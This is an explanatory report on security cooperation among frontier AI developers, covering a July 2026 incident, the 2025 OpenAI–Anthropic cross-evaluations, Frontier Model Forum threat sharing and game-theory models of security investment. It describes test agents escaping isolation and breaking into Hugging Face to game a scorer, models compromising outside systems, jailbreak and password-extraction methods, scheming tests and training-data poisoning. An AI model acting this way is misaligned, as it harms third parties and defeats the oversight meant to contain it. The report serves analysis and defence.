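# Security cooperation between frontier AI developers, and who should set their shared standards

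## What is security cooperation between AI developers, and why would rivals want it?

AI developers cooperate on security when they help one another protect their models, and the computers that run them, from theft, tampering and unauthorised use, even as they compete to build the most capable models. The companies concerned are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Their cooperation can range from a warning about a new kind of attack to a written standard with outside inspectors. An incident in July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, shows why rivals might want to cooperate.

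### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task on its own by running commands and using software. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could attack computer systems, which developers test to learn what safeguards a model will need on release. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had left off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking because it wanted to find the upper limit of their ability. The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. Between 9 and 13 July they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

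No person had told the agents to do so. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the research organisation Redwood Research examined the agents' records at OpenAI's request. Forlini (2026) reported their findings in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. About 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them went on to take part in the attack. METR and Redwood found that the agents entered Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, whereas press accounts had described an attempt to steal the answers. The agents already had a way to produce the answers and put nearly all their effort into getting the scorer to accept them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer in use did not make the check that the agents were trying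 to beat, so the break-in gained them nothing.

Hugging Face bore most of the damage outside OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the keys and passwords that its services use. The company found no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public, but it had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and call in forensic specialists. The agents also used four accounts on four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Early reports that they had hacked Modal Labs, a cloud company, were wrong. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) explains that they got in through an unsecured application that one of Modal's customers was running. The incident also affected OpenAI's own research network but, according to the company,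 not customer data.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had accessed its data. OpenAI began its own inquiry after an internal alert on 19 July, traced the intrusion to its own agents the next day, and told the public on 21 July. One of its teams had noticed message-board activity and unauthorized internet access in late May, but the people who handled the later alarms never learned why this mattered.

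OpenAI then locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on the models it was preparing for release. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed to a two-week pause, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The company also tightened the isolation of its test machines, extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, and set a rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but that figure deserves some caution because OpenAI improved the monitor knowing about the incident.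 The outside review covered only the events of 7 to 13 July.

### What there is to protect

The July case concerned only some of what a frontier developer has to guard. The most valuable item is usually the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the owner's permission or supervision. Training code and methods come next, because a competitor or government that has them can make a similar model for less. Developers also have to guard the details of their safeguards, the filters, refusals and monitors meant to prevent harmful use, because an attacker who learns how these work is better placed to get round them. Finally, they have to secure the computers on which AI agents run, which is where OpenAI's defences failed. Unlike an outside thief, the agents were already inside and could use OpenAI's own computing power.

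So security has to mean protecting models, weights, code and computers against theft, tampering and unauthorised use, whether by people or by AI agents. It is one part of safety, the wider aim that a model does no serious harm. A developer could guard its weights perfectly and still sell a model that gives dangerous medical advice, which would be a failure of safety alone. A security failure can also lead to a safety problem, as when a thief steals a well-behaved model and removes its refusals. The July incident involved both kinds of failure. OpenAI traced it partly to how its models behaved (cheating on tests, persisting with impossible tasks, taking instructions from other agents) and partly to missing monitors and inadequate isolation. Stronger isolation would have contained the agents but would not have corrected their behaviour.

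### The forms that cooperation can take

Much of the vocabulary here comes from the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that several large developers founded in 2023. They fund it and share security information through it. People in the field often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes between them.

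Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of knowledge about threats, weaknesses and lessons learned. It is usually voluntary and depends on trust. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority that a defined event has happened, normally because a law or agreement requires it. Incident response is containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering.

| | Purpose | Timing | Direction |
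|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Learning together and preventing harm | Continuous, ahead of any particular incident | Several ways, among companies, researchers and governments |
| Incident reporting | Giving an authority awareness and oversight | After an incident, within a set period | One way, usually from company to authority |
| Incident response | Containing and repairing the damage | In real time, once someone has identified the incident | Depends on the case |

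The July case involved all three. Hugging Face notified law enforcement, which is close to incident reporting. OpenAI and Hugging Face then worked together on the forensic investigation, which is response. The technical accounts that both companies published and OpenAI's private notice to the maker of the flawed software are information sharing. What OpenAI's team saw in late May doesn't fit neatly into any of the three, because nobody passed it on. The Forum thinks such near misses and early signals belong in voluntary channels, because a legal duty to report every anomaly would give an authority more reports than it could handle.

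The Forum wants the three kept apart because companies will tell their rivals less about weaknesses if doing so triggers a duty to tell a regulator too. It also asks for reporting deadlines that leave time for analysis. The July record gives that request some support, because a report filed within days would have misstated the agents' motive and left out four other accounts. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were looking for test solutions, an explanation that METR and Redwood corrected five weeks later. The four accounts came to light only in an update on 28 July.

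Yet the early, partly mistaken announcement did a great deal of good. After reading it, Anthropic went back through its own cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that three of its models had compromised the systems of three outside organisations. A misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the tests, had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models reached those systems without breaking out. PBS reported that two of the three organisations told Anthropic they had not noticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found only in August, when it searched some 481 million transcripts. Anthropic published its first three cases on 30 July,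 nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. Had OpenAI waited for a complete analysis, Anthropic would presumably have started looking in late August. The Forum's advice on reporting deadlines is best read with the knowledge that its members would have to meet them.

The main reason for rivals to want information sharing is that a failure at one developer is evidence about failures that others have not found yet. The companies run similar tests in similar environments and sometimes hire the same contractors. Hugging Face's experience adds a second reason. When its staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack records, the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Forlini reported that the models were Anthropic's. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. OpenAI later added Hugging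 Face to its access programme for vetted defenders, but such access is most useful when arranged before an attack.

Developers can also cooperate through mutual testing, in which they run their own tests on each other's models or safeguards, on the theory that a rival's staff will try things the owner's staff did not think of. This usually happens as a bilateral exchange, in which two developers test each other's models or trade security information directly. A common standard is more demanding. It is a written requirement that several developers follow and can be checked against. News reports in September 2026 said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body to write such standards, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. A norm is weaker than a standard because it is only a practice that developers expect of one another, whether or not anyone writes it down or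 enforces it. Anthropic was appealing for a norm when it encouraged other labs to review their tests as it had done, and a lab that ignored the appeal would have broken no rule.

A company that discloses a security incident can face investigations and lawsuits, as OpenAI did after the July incident. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about its models. About five weeks after OpenAI published its full account, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued it in California over the break-in, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. OpenAI called the suit meritless. At the hearing Liu covered, Senator Andy Kim worried that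 many incidents never become public. His concern is reasonable, because a company that finds a problem nobody else has noticed has reason to stay quiet after seeing what happened to OpenAI. The Forum similarly observes in its brief that sharing quickly loses value once participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive position.

### Why self-interest may buy too little security

Sharing information takes few resources compared with securing a company against a determined thief. Security requires money and staff and slows research, and each developer pays for its own. In *Interdependent Security* (2003), the economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal explain why companies with a lot to lose might still spend too little on security without outside encouragement. Their leading case is an airline that must decide whether to screen baggage. Screening its own passengers' bags removes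 the danger from those bags, but not from bags that another airline accepted unscreened and then transferred.

In the simplest version of their model, each of two airlines faces a loss *L*. An airline that does not screen its own bags suffers that loss from one of them with probability *p*. If the other airline does not screen, a bag from that airline causes the loss with probability *q*. Screening costs *c*. An airline whose partner screens should screen too if *c* is less than *pL*, the expected loss it avoids. If the partner does not screen, *c* must be less than *pL*(1 − *q*), because screening is worth less when the partner's bag might have destroyed the plane anyway. The whole argument depends on the assumption that a second disaster adds nothing to the first.

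Stolen AI models fit the assumption rather well. If two labs hold equivalent models, a thief who steals one gains little by stealing the other. Suppose a theft from either lab makes each of them lose 100, through a lost lead, misuse that brings new restrictions on both, or whatever else they fear. Thieves succeed against an unsecured lab with probability 0.4, independently of the other lab. Securing a lab costs it 30 and always prevents theft from it.

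If neither lab secures itself, the chance that both escape theft is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. That leaves a 0.64 chance of at least one theft, so each lab expects to lose 64. A lab that secures itself alone pays 30 and still expects to lose 40 from theft at the other lab, for a total of 70. If both secure themselves, each pays 30 and loses nothing more. If one lab then drops its security, it saves 30 but takes on an expected loss of 40.

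| What the labs do | Expected cost when security costs 30 | Expected cost when security costs 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Both secure | 30 each | 45 each |
| Only one secures | 70 for the secure lab, 40 for the other | 85 for the secure lab, 40 for the other |
| Neither secures | 64 each | 64 each |

In the middle column, a lab does better to secure its systems if its rival is secure (30 against 40) and to leave them unsecured if its rival is not (64 against 70). Two outcomes are therefore stable, one where both labs are secure and one where neither is. Both labs would prefer the first, but they can get stuck in the second because neither gains by securing its systems alone. Economists call this a coordination problem, and the obstacle is each lab's doubt about what the other will do.

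If a lab puts the probability that its rival is secure at *r*, it expects to lose 70 − 40*r* by securing and 64 − 24*r* by not securing. Securing is the better choice if *r* is above 0.375, which requires only modest trust. But the trust required rises steeply with the cost of securing. At a cost of 38, the lab would need to be more than 87.5 per cent sure that its rival is secure.

If security costs 45, the problem becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by defecting whatever the other does. With a secure rival, a lab loses 40 if it defects and 45 if it doesn't. With an unsecured rival, it loses 64 if it defects and 85 if it doesn't. Both labs therefore defect and lose 64 each, when they would have lost only 45 each if both had secured themselves. Trust doesn't help, because even a lab that is certain its rival is secure saves money by defecting.

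The two cases call for different remedies. In the first, assurance is enough. Each lab needs good evidence that the other has done its part, which could come from exchanging test results or from a credible outside inspection. Once both are secure, neither wants to stop. Wharton Magazine made the same point about Kunreuther and Heal's other examples, noting that when every apartment in a building has sprinklers, nobody has a reason to tear them out. In the second case, the labs need enforcement, meaning a penalty that makes defection cost more than it saves. Assurance reduces the penalty required. At a cost of 45, a lab that believes its rival is unsecured will invest in security only if the penalty exceeds 21. If it is sure its rival is secure, a penalty of just over 5 is enough.

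Security is not necessarily a prisoner's dilemma for AI developers, because a lab that protects itself gets a good part of the benefit. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the phrase to the pace of AI development, where it may well be right. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition acknowledging that no lab could slow down alone. Whether the phrase also fits security depends on costs and risks that no developer can measure well, and the answer may differ from one protective measure to the next. A norm can be enough for cheap measures that every developer would keep if the others did, but probably not for expensive ones.

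Legal liability could also change the labs' incentives. If each lab had to pay for the damage its own lapses did to the other, an unsecured lab with a secure rival would expect to lose 80 and would accept any security cost below that. At the September hearing, Hawley argued more broadly that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Kunreuther and Heal liked liability in theory but doubted it would work in practice, because someone has to prove whose failure caused the loss. Days after the attack, Hugging Face could not say which model had driven it. Proof would often be harder to get when weights are stolen, since a thief has good reason to hide the theft.

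### What the example leaves out

There are more than two frontier labs, and a larger number weakens each lab's incentive to invest in security alone. In the airline version, a transferred bomb can destroy only one plane, so the danger each airline poses to any other shrinks as airlines multiply. Kunreuther and Heal treat computer viruses differently because one infected machine can infect all the rest, and copied weights behave more like a virus than a bomb. With five equivalent labs, security would be worth only about 5 to a lab that invested alone, down from 24 with two labs. If security cost 30, a single holdout would also be enough to undo an agreement, because security would be worth only 24 to each of the other four, and each would do better to stop paying. These figures exaggerate the effect, since a 40 per cent chance of theft is high, but the same pattern holds at lower probabilities.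 Real developers also differ in size, wealth and exposure. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the theory to unequal parties and gives conditions for tipping, in which a change by some parties leads the others to follow. A few large developers might prompt the rest to invest in security in this way.

Security can also fail. OpenAI had tested the environment that its agents escaped from. Suppose that spending 30 on security cuts the chance of theft from 0.4 to 0.1, a reduction most security officers would welcome. Two secure labs then expect to lose 49 each, including the cost of security, while a lab that drops its security when the other keeps it expects to lose 46. At the same cost, what was a coordination problem is now a prisoner's dilemma. Since all real protection is imperfect, this shifts the case towards enforcement.

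The example also assumes that thieves choose targets without regard to how well they are protected. Real thieves may look for the lab with the weakest security. Kunreuther and Heal noted that a visible burglar alarm sends burglars to the neighbours' houses, which benefits the alarm's owner. Among labs with equivalent models, no lab would benefit for long, because the thief can steal an equivalent model from another lab. If attackers choose targets this way, one lab's spending mostly moves the theft elsewhere, and the group's security depends on its worst-protected lab.

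The largest omission is harm to the public, since the loss of 100 counts only what a theft costs the labs. Suppose a theft also costs everyone else 1,000, and security costs each lab 70. The labs could trust each other completely, bind themselves with penalties, and still agree to do nothing, because each would be paying 70 to avoid an expected loss of 64. The public would then face an expected loss of 640, which the two labs could have prevented for a total of 140. Kunreuther and Heal gave the same kind of outside harm as a justification for building codes, since a building's collapse hurts people other than its owners. Cooperation can bring rivals up to the level of security that serves them as a group. The more of the harm that falls outside the group, the further that level is from what everyone else needs, and developers have little reason of their own to count that harm.

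## What have two developers exchanged directly with each other?

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. This is the best-documented direct exchange between two frontier developers. The tests covered the models' behavior, and neither company examined how well the other protects its weights or networks. In 2026 the two companies negotiated a legally binding agreement to test each other's models again, but abandoned it after reaching the contract stage.

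### The 2025 tests

OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI (2025) published its results on 27 August in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*, and Anthropic released its own at the same time. OpenAI's staff used the Claude models only through Anthropic's public API, which lets any paying customer send requests to a model and receive its answers. An API gives users no access to a model's weights and very little information about the computers running it.

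Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model because these would have interfered with the tests. They kept the refusals the models learned in training, since these were part of what the testers wanted to measure. An ordinary customer would have faced both kinds of safeguard, so a model that failed a test might still have been hard to misuse in its commercial form.

Some of OpenAI's tests are close to security tests because they measure how well a model resists a hostile user. In one, the testers hid a password in the model's system prompt, the instructions a business gives a model before a user's conversation begins, and then tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores. In a harder variant, Opus 4 revealed the password at least once. It recognised the trick and concluded that it should return nothing, but included the password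 in its explanation.

OpenAI also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. It disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. The Claude models were weakest when the question was in the past tense, as if the user were asking about history. o3 resisted this better, but it also worked on o4-mini. When a prompt asked how restaurant owners used to fool health inspectors, o4-mini explained how to forge temperature logs and tamper with meters.

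The raw jailbreak scores put the two Claude models slightly behind o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read many of the failures and concluded that the automatic grader's mistakes caused most of the gap. One prompt asked what a landlord could say to keep out families and disabled tenants without admitting it. Opus 4 replied with a list of lawful criteria and a reminder of the landlord's legal duties, which the grader marked as a failure.

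The companies' models differed more on hallucination, where a model presents a false statement as fact. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of questions in some tests, and their accuracy was still low when they answered. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more false statements. OpenAI had restricted tools such as web browsing for these tests, so the models might well do better in ordinary use.

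Another set of tests looked for scheming, which includes lying to users and deliberately underperforming. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that OpenAI used 13 scenarios from Apollo Research, a safety lab, and that scheming rates averaged below 25 per cent. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 schemed least, while Anthropic's Opus 4 with reasoning switched on and OpenAI's o4-mini did worse. With each company at both ends of the range, a model's developer was a poor guide to its score.

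Anthropic's tests placed OpenAI's models in long, high-stakes simulations. In a passage VentureBeat quotes, Anthropic said that such tests are likely to catch behaviour that ordinary pre-release testing would miss. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models appeared seriously misaligned and o3 was the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, and some of their answers included detailed instructions for making drugs.

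These results can't be used to rank the models, and OpenAI advised against doing so, because each company knew its own models far better than its rival's. In one test, OpenAI took prompts that its human attackers had used successfully against particular OpenAI models and replayed them to Claude. Claude did better than o3, but a fair comparison would have needed attackers who had spent as long looking for Claude's weaknesses.

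### What came of the tests

OpenAI said GPT-5 improved on several of the weaknesses Anthropic had found, including flattery of users and willingness to help with misuse. But GPT-5 had come out in early August, before either company published its results, and OpenAI said Anthropic's findings broadly matched work it already had under way. The exercise probably confirmed OpenAI's priorities more than it changed them. OpenAI also said it had benefited from scenarios outside its usual range, such as tests of whether a model would act as a whistleblower.

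Anthropic later released Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to build test situations for other models, as its *Alignment Science Blog* describes. With a tool like this, a developer can buy access to a rival's model and test it as a customer, which raises the question of how much two companies need an agreement. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also got relaxed safeguards and consent to the tests from each other. The consent mattered because Anthropic had recently restricted OpenAI's access to Claude for violating its terms of service, according to SQ Magazine.

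### The agreement that fell through

The second attempt became public in September 2026 through The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, which places the talks before that summer's run of security incidents. A Chinese news summary of the article, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, describes the terms. The two companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement to run a series of tests on each other's models for flaws and possible dangers. Each would get API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and each promised not to keep the other's data. The summary's headline says the companies are still in talks, but its text places the discussions earlier in the year.

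The promise about data would presumably have protected both sides. A tester collects thousands of answers from the rival's model and could use them for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The model's owner receives the tester's questions on its servers. If it trained on them, its next model would pass the tests without necessarily being any safer.

The best available account of how the talks ended is second-hand. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relies on a podcast's summary of the reporting. According to that summary, the companies reached the formal contracting stage and later abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". Ehsan's own explanations for this are guesses.

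One objection is that a tester learns where the rival's model fails and collects outputs it could use for distillation. This would be a serious concern if the companies shared unreleased models. It is a weaker objection to the 2026 draft, which covered only models that any customer could already pay to use, unless the companies also meant to relax their safeguards as they had the year before.

His point about liability seems stronger to me than the one about secrets, if a reader will forgive the comparison of two guesses.

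If a rival warned a company in writing about a danger, and the company kept selling the model and someone came to harm, the warning would be used in court as evidence that the company knew. This applies even to models already on sale, and a binding contract would have made such warnings routine. Ehsan concludes that mutual testing almost certainly cannot stay voluntary. The 2025 exercise is some evidence against his conclusion, since both companies let a rival publish their models' faults, but it was a single pilot.

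New talks would face more legal risk than the earlier ones. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covers a September suit that accuses the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow their AI development. The suit came after the earlier talks failed, so it doesn't explain why they failed.

It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic have returned to the draft. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in mid-September that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026) adds that the companies had been in contact for several weeks. Neither account links these broader three-company talks to the abandoned agreement.

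InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proposals within hours of each other on 30 November. Anthropic proposed a waiting period before developers use a new model to improve later ones, and OpenAI proposed two safety principles for the whole industry. Anthropic also acknowledged in a footnote that OpenAI had begun assessing the risks of its internal training and deployment that summer. Rivals can evidently learn from each other's public statements, but they cannot use those statements to check each other.

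### Other direct exchanges

There are few other cases of two frontier developers exchanging something directly. OpenAI and Hugging Face did their joint forensic work in July 2026 only because an attack forced them to, and Hugging Face is a host rather than a frontier developer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information about adversarial distillation, in which someone distils a model against its owner's terms. They do this through the Frontier Model Forum, so it is a group arrangement.

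Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, made a more ambitious proposal in September. He wants the leading companies to open their models to one another through APIs before release, so that each can run its own tests, according to 李 in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*. Audits of the access logs would show whether a tester was trying to copy the model. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan. Testing before release would fix a weakness of the 2025 exercise, whose results on OpenAI's models came out after GPT-5 had launched. It would also expose much more of what the companies want to keep from each other.

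### What two companies can and cannot do for each other

A rival's researchers are unusually good testers because they build the same kind of system and know where such systems tend to fail. Anthropic also argued in 2025 that no single team could explore all the useful tests. The tester benefits too. OpenAI learned from running its tests on unfamiliar models that its grader mishandled polite refusals, and that this happened more often with Claude's answers than with those of its own models.

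Two companies can also move quickly. Claude Opus 4 was released in May 2025, and both sets of results were public by the end of August. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run, though it thought shared tools would make later rounds easier and that independent testers could help with this.

Trust is harder to judge. OpenAI's staff corrected the jailbreak results in Anthropic's favour, which suggests that the researchers dealt fairly with each other. Relations between the companies were worse. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports that executives at both had pressed the bankers advising on their stock-market listings for insight into the other's plans. Goodwill among researchers can be enough for a pilot, but a lasting agreement also needs the support of executives and their lawyers.

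The main limitation for security is that prompting a rival's commercial model through an API provides no evidence about the rival's defences. Under the 2026 draft, Anthropic could not have examined the monitoring and isolation that failed at OpenAI in July. To give a rival real assurance, a lab would have to let the rival's staff inspect or attack its defences. Few companies would want a competitor to have that knowledge, which is a good reason to have an outsider do this work instead.

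A bilateral agreement also doesn't bind anyone else. Two careful companies can test each other thoroughly and still suffer from a theft at a third. Either partner can leave, and although a binding contract makes that harder while it lasts, nobody has to sign or renew one, as the 2026 talks showed. The partners also choose what to release to the public. They published a great deal in 2025, but the failed agreement became known only through the press.

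Ehsan also worries that two dominant labs could certify each other, which would make it harder for smaller companies to compete and would not make anyone much safer. The 2025 results show no sign of leniency, since both companies published unflattering findings. The temptation to be lenient would be greater if companies needed a rival's approval to sell a model.

The number of agreements also grows quickly as more companies take part. For every pair among *n* companies to have one, they need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements, so two companies need one and six need 15. Because testing runs in both directions, those 15 agreements mean 30 rounds of tests, possibly on 15 different sets of terms. Six companies could manage with six agreements if each exchanged tests with only two others, but each would then have no direct evidence about the remaining three. A seventh company would have to negotiate six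 more agreements to exchange tests with all the others, whereas it could join a common arrangement by signing once.

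## How do developers share threat information as a group?

The largest American AI developers share threat information through the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement that lets each company warn the others about an attack or a weakness without negotiating terms with each of them. The Forum reports that members have used it to exchange attack methods and strengthen their defences. The Forum has published no figures or cases, so outsiders can't tell how much the agreement has achieved.

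### The March 2025 agreement

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, lawyers and technical experts from the member companies spent about a year working out with the Forum what rivals could tell each other. Sharing is voluntary, only members receive the reports, and each report must fall into one of three categories. The examples in this table are illustrative and not taken from known reports.

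| Category | What it covers | Example of a report | What another developer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws in a model or its safeguards | Someone has planted harmful text in a public code collection that developers use for training | Remove the text before its next training run |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it | The internet addresses and methods of an intruder who tried to reach a lab's weights | Search its own records for the same intruder |
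| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | A new model can attack a company network without human help | Test its own models for the same ability |

Malicious text planted in training data can compromise a model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe how a security researcher put such text into public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safeguards. The paper also cites work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes. Developers train on much of the same public text, so a company that finds planted text could protect all the others by reporting it, and would lose almost nothing by doing so.

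When a member company chooses to report a threat, it sends the report through the Frontier Model Forum's confidential channel to staff at other companies who work on that kind of problem. They may use it only for purposes listed in the Forum's May 2026 brief, such as detecting threats, testing models, fixing weaknesses in their own systems and preparing for incidents. They may also turn a report into training data if the aim is to close a known safety gap. These limits would be hard to police, because training that makes a model safer can also make it a better product.

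The information members share stays within the group. In its public accounts, the Frontier Model Forum doesn't explain whether a company can report anonymously, how soon it should report, or what happens to a member that misuses what it learns. The Forum told a government workshop in May 2026 that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, so warning other members doesn't replace any notice a company owes an authority.

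The Frontier Model Forum, the organisation behind this sharing, is small. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $3 million for the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before. Each member has one seat on the board, and most directors work on policy or public affairs.

### Who is missing

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company has to show that it can build or run frontier models at scale. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, the company must also publish how it evaluates and reduces risks, have a review process that can delay a release, support outside research, and commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years.

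Several important developers do not belong to the Forum. In 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies that had published a policy for handling severe risks from their models. Half of them were not Forum members: Elon Musk's xAI, the chipmaker Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. No Chinese developer is a member either. The published criteria don't exclude Chinese developers, but the current members seem unlikely to admit a company from the country they accuse of copying their models.

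These gaps matter because a warning shared among only six companies may never reach the developer with the weakest protection. The Forum said in February 2026 that it would try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it still described this as a plan.

### What members have shared

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used shared information to write guidance and assemble test questions on biology and cybersecurity requests that could come from either a researcher or an attacker. It planned to circulate some of this material privately because publishing it would help attackers.

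Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) presented the agreement as an established channel that Congress should build on, but gave no example of an attack it had stopped. The May brief claimed "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" without describing any.

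The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an outside assessment of AI companies, had already found it unclear how members were using the agreement. The Forum's later accounts answer only part of that question. Outsiders cannot tell how many reports members have sent, which companies sent them, or whether a member has ever withheld something serious. There are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret, but the Forum could publish the number of reports in each category and the usual delay between finding a problem and warning other members without helping an attacker.

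### Pooling evidence of distillation

The best-known use of the channel is the effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to detect adversarial distillation by Chinese competitors. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, described the April news as an announcement by the companies, but Bloomberg attributed it to unnamed people familiar with the matter.

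A distiller needs many answers from a model and, ideally, the reasoning behind them. Developers usually hide a model's full reasoning, so distillers write prompts to draw it out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* describes prompts that ask the model to solve hard science problems and show each step, to correct a chain of reasoning that the distiller supplies, or to grade another model's answers and explain the marks.

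Honest customers make all of these requests too, so a single request proves nothing. A pattern across many requests would be a useful signal, such as several hundred new accounts that share a few payment cards, send problems in an identical format day and night, and always ask for the full reasoning.

Even a good detector will mostly flag innocent people if distillers are rare. Suppose one heavy user in 1,000 is a distiller, and a developer's detector flags 90 per cent of distillers and 1 per cent of honest heavy users. Only about 8 per cent of the customers it flags are distillers. If developers share their flags and find that a second, equally accurate detector has independently flagged the same customer, the probability that the customer is a distiller rises to about 89 per cent.

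That calculation assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. A firm that compares AI models, for example, sends the same hard questions to every developer and would probably set off every detector. If the other developer's detector also flagged half of the honest customers already under suspicion, a customer flagged by both would have only about a 14 per cent chance of being a distiller. A company that shared every suspicion in this example would also compromise privacy by giving its rivals details of about eleven honest customers for each distiller.

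Pooling also saves time. A distiller that Anthropic blocks can open accounts with OpenAI the same day. If Anthropic shares the payment details and the wording of the prompts, OpenAI can start looking for them at once. Pooling doesn't help much if the distiller buys other people's conversations with a model, because the developer then sees only ordinary customers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, identified these purchases as the harder problem.

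Sharing information about distillation may protect the public as well as the companies' revenue. The public-safety argument is that distillation copies a model's abilities but not its safeguards. Meserole warned the subcommittee that criminals could misuse a distilled model once someone had released it openly, and that hostile states could use distilled models against the United States. He overstated the case when he said that no effort to secure American infrastructure would work without action on distillation, since repairing a water company's software protects it whichever model an attacker uses.

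Developers have an obvious commercial motive to block distillation. Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* explains that distillation lets a company build a cheaper model that mirrors a more powerful one. The cheaper model takes customers from the original whether or not it is dangerous. Such a model can also do some good, as Hugging Face found when it turned to a Chinese model after the July attack.

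The Forum's account of adversarial distillation doesn't separate the two motives, because it relies partly on whether the distiller has broken terms of use that the developer wrote. A competitor that copied a model's writing ability could break those terms even if it added excellent safeguards of its own. The safety case is strongest where distillers want skill in hacking or in biology and chemistry, and much weaker for general reasoning, which the Forum also lists as a target. Only the members know which kind of distillation takes up most of their effort.

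*AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that industry defences against distillation are necessary but insufficient, and that government should act. It notes that large-scale distillation still takes a lot of computing power, so limits on chip exports would also restrict it.

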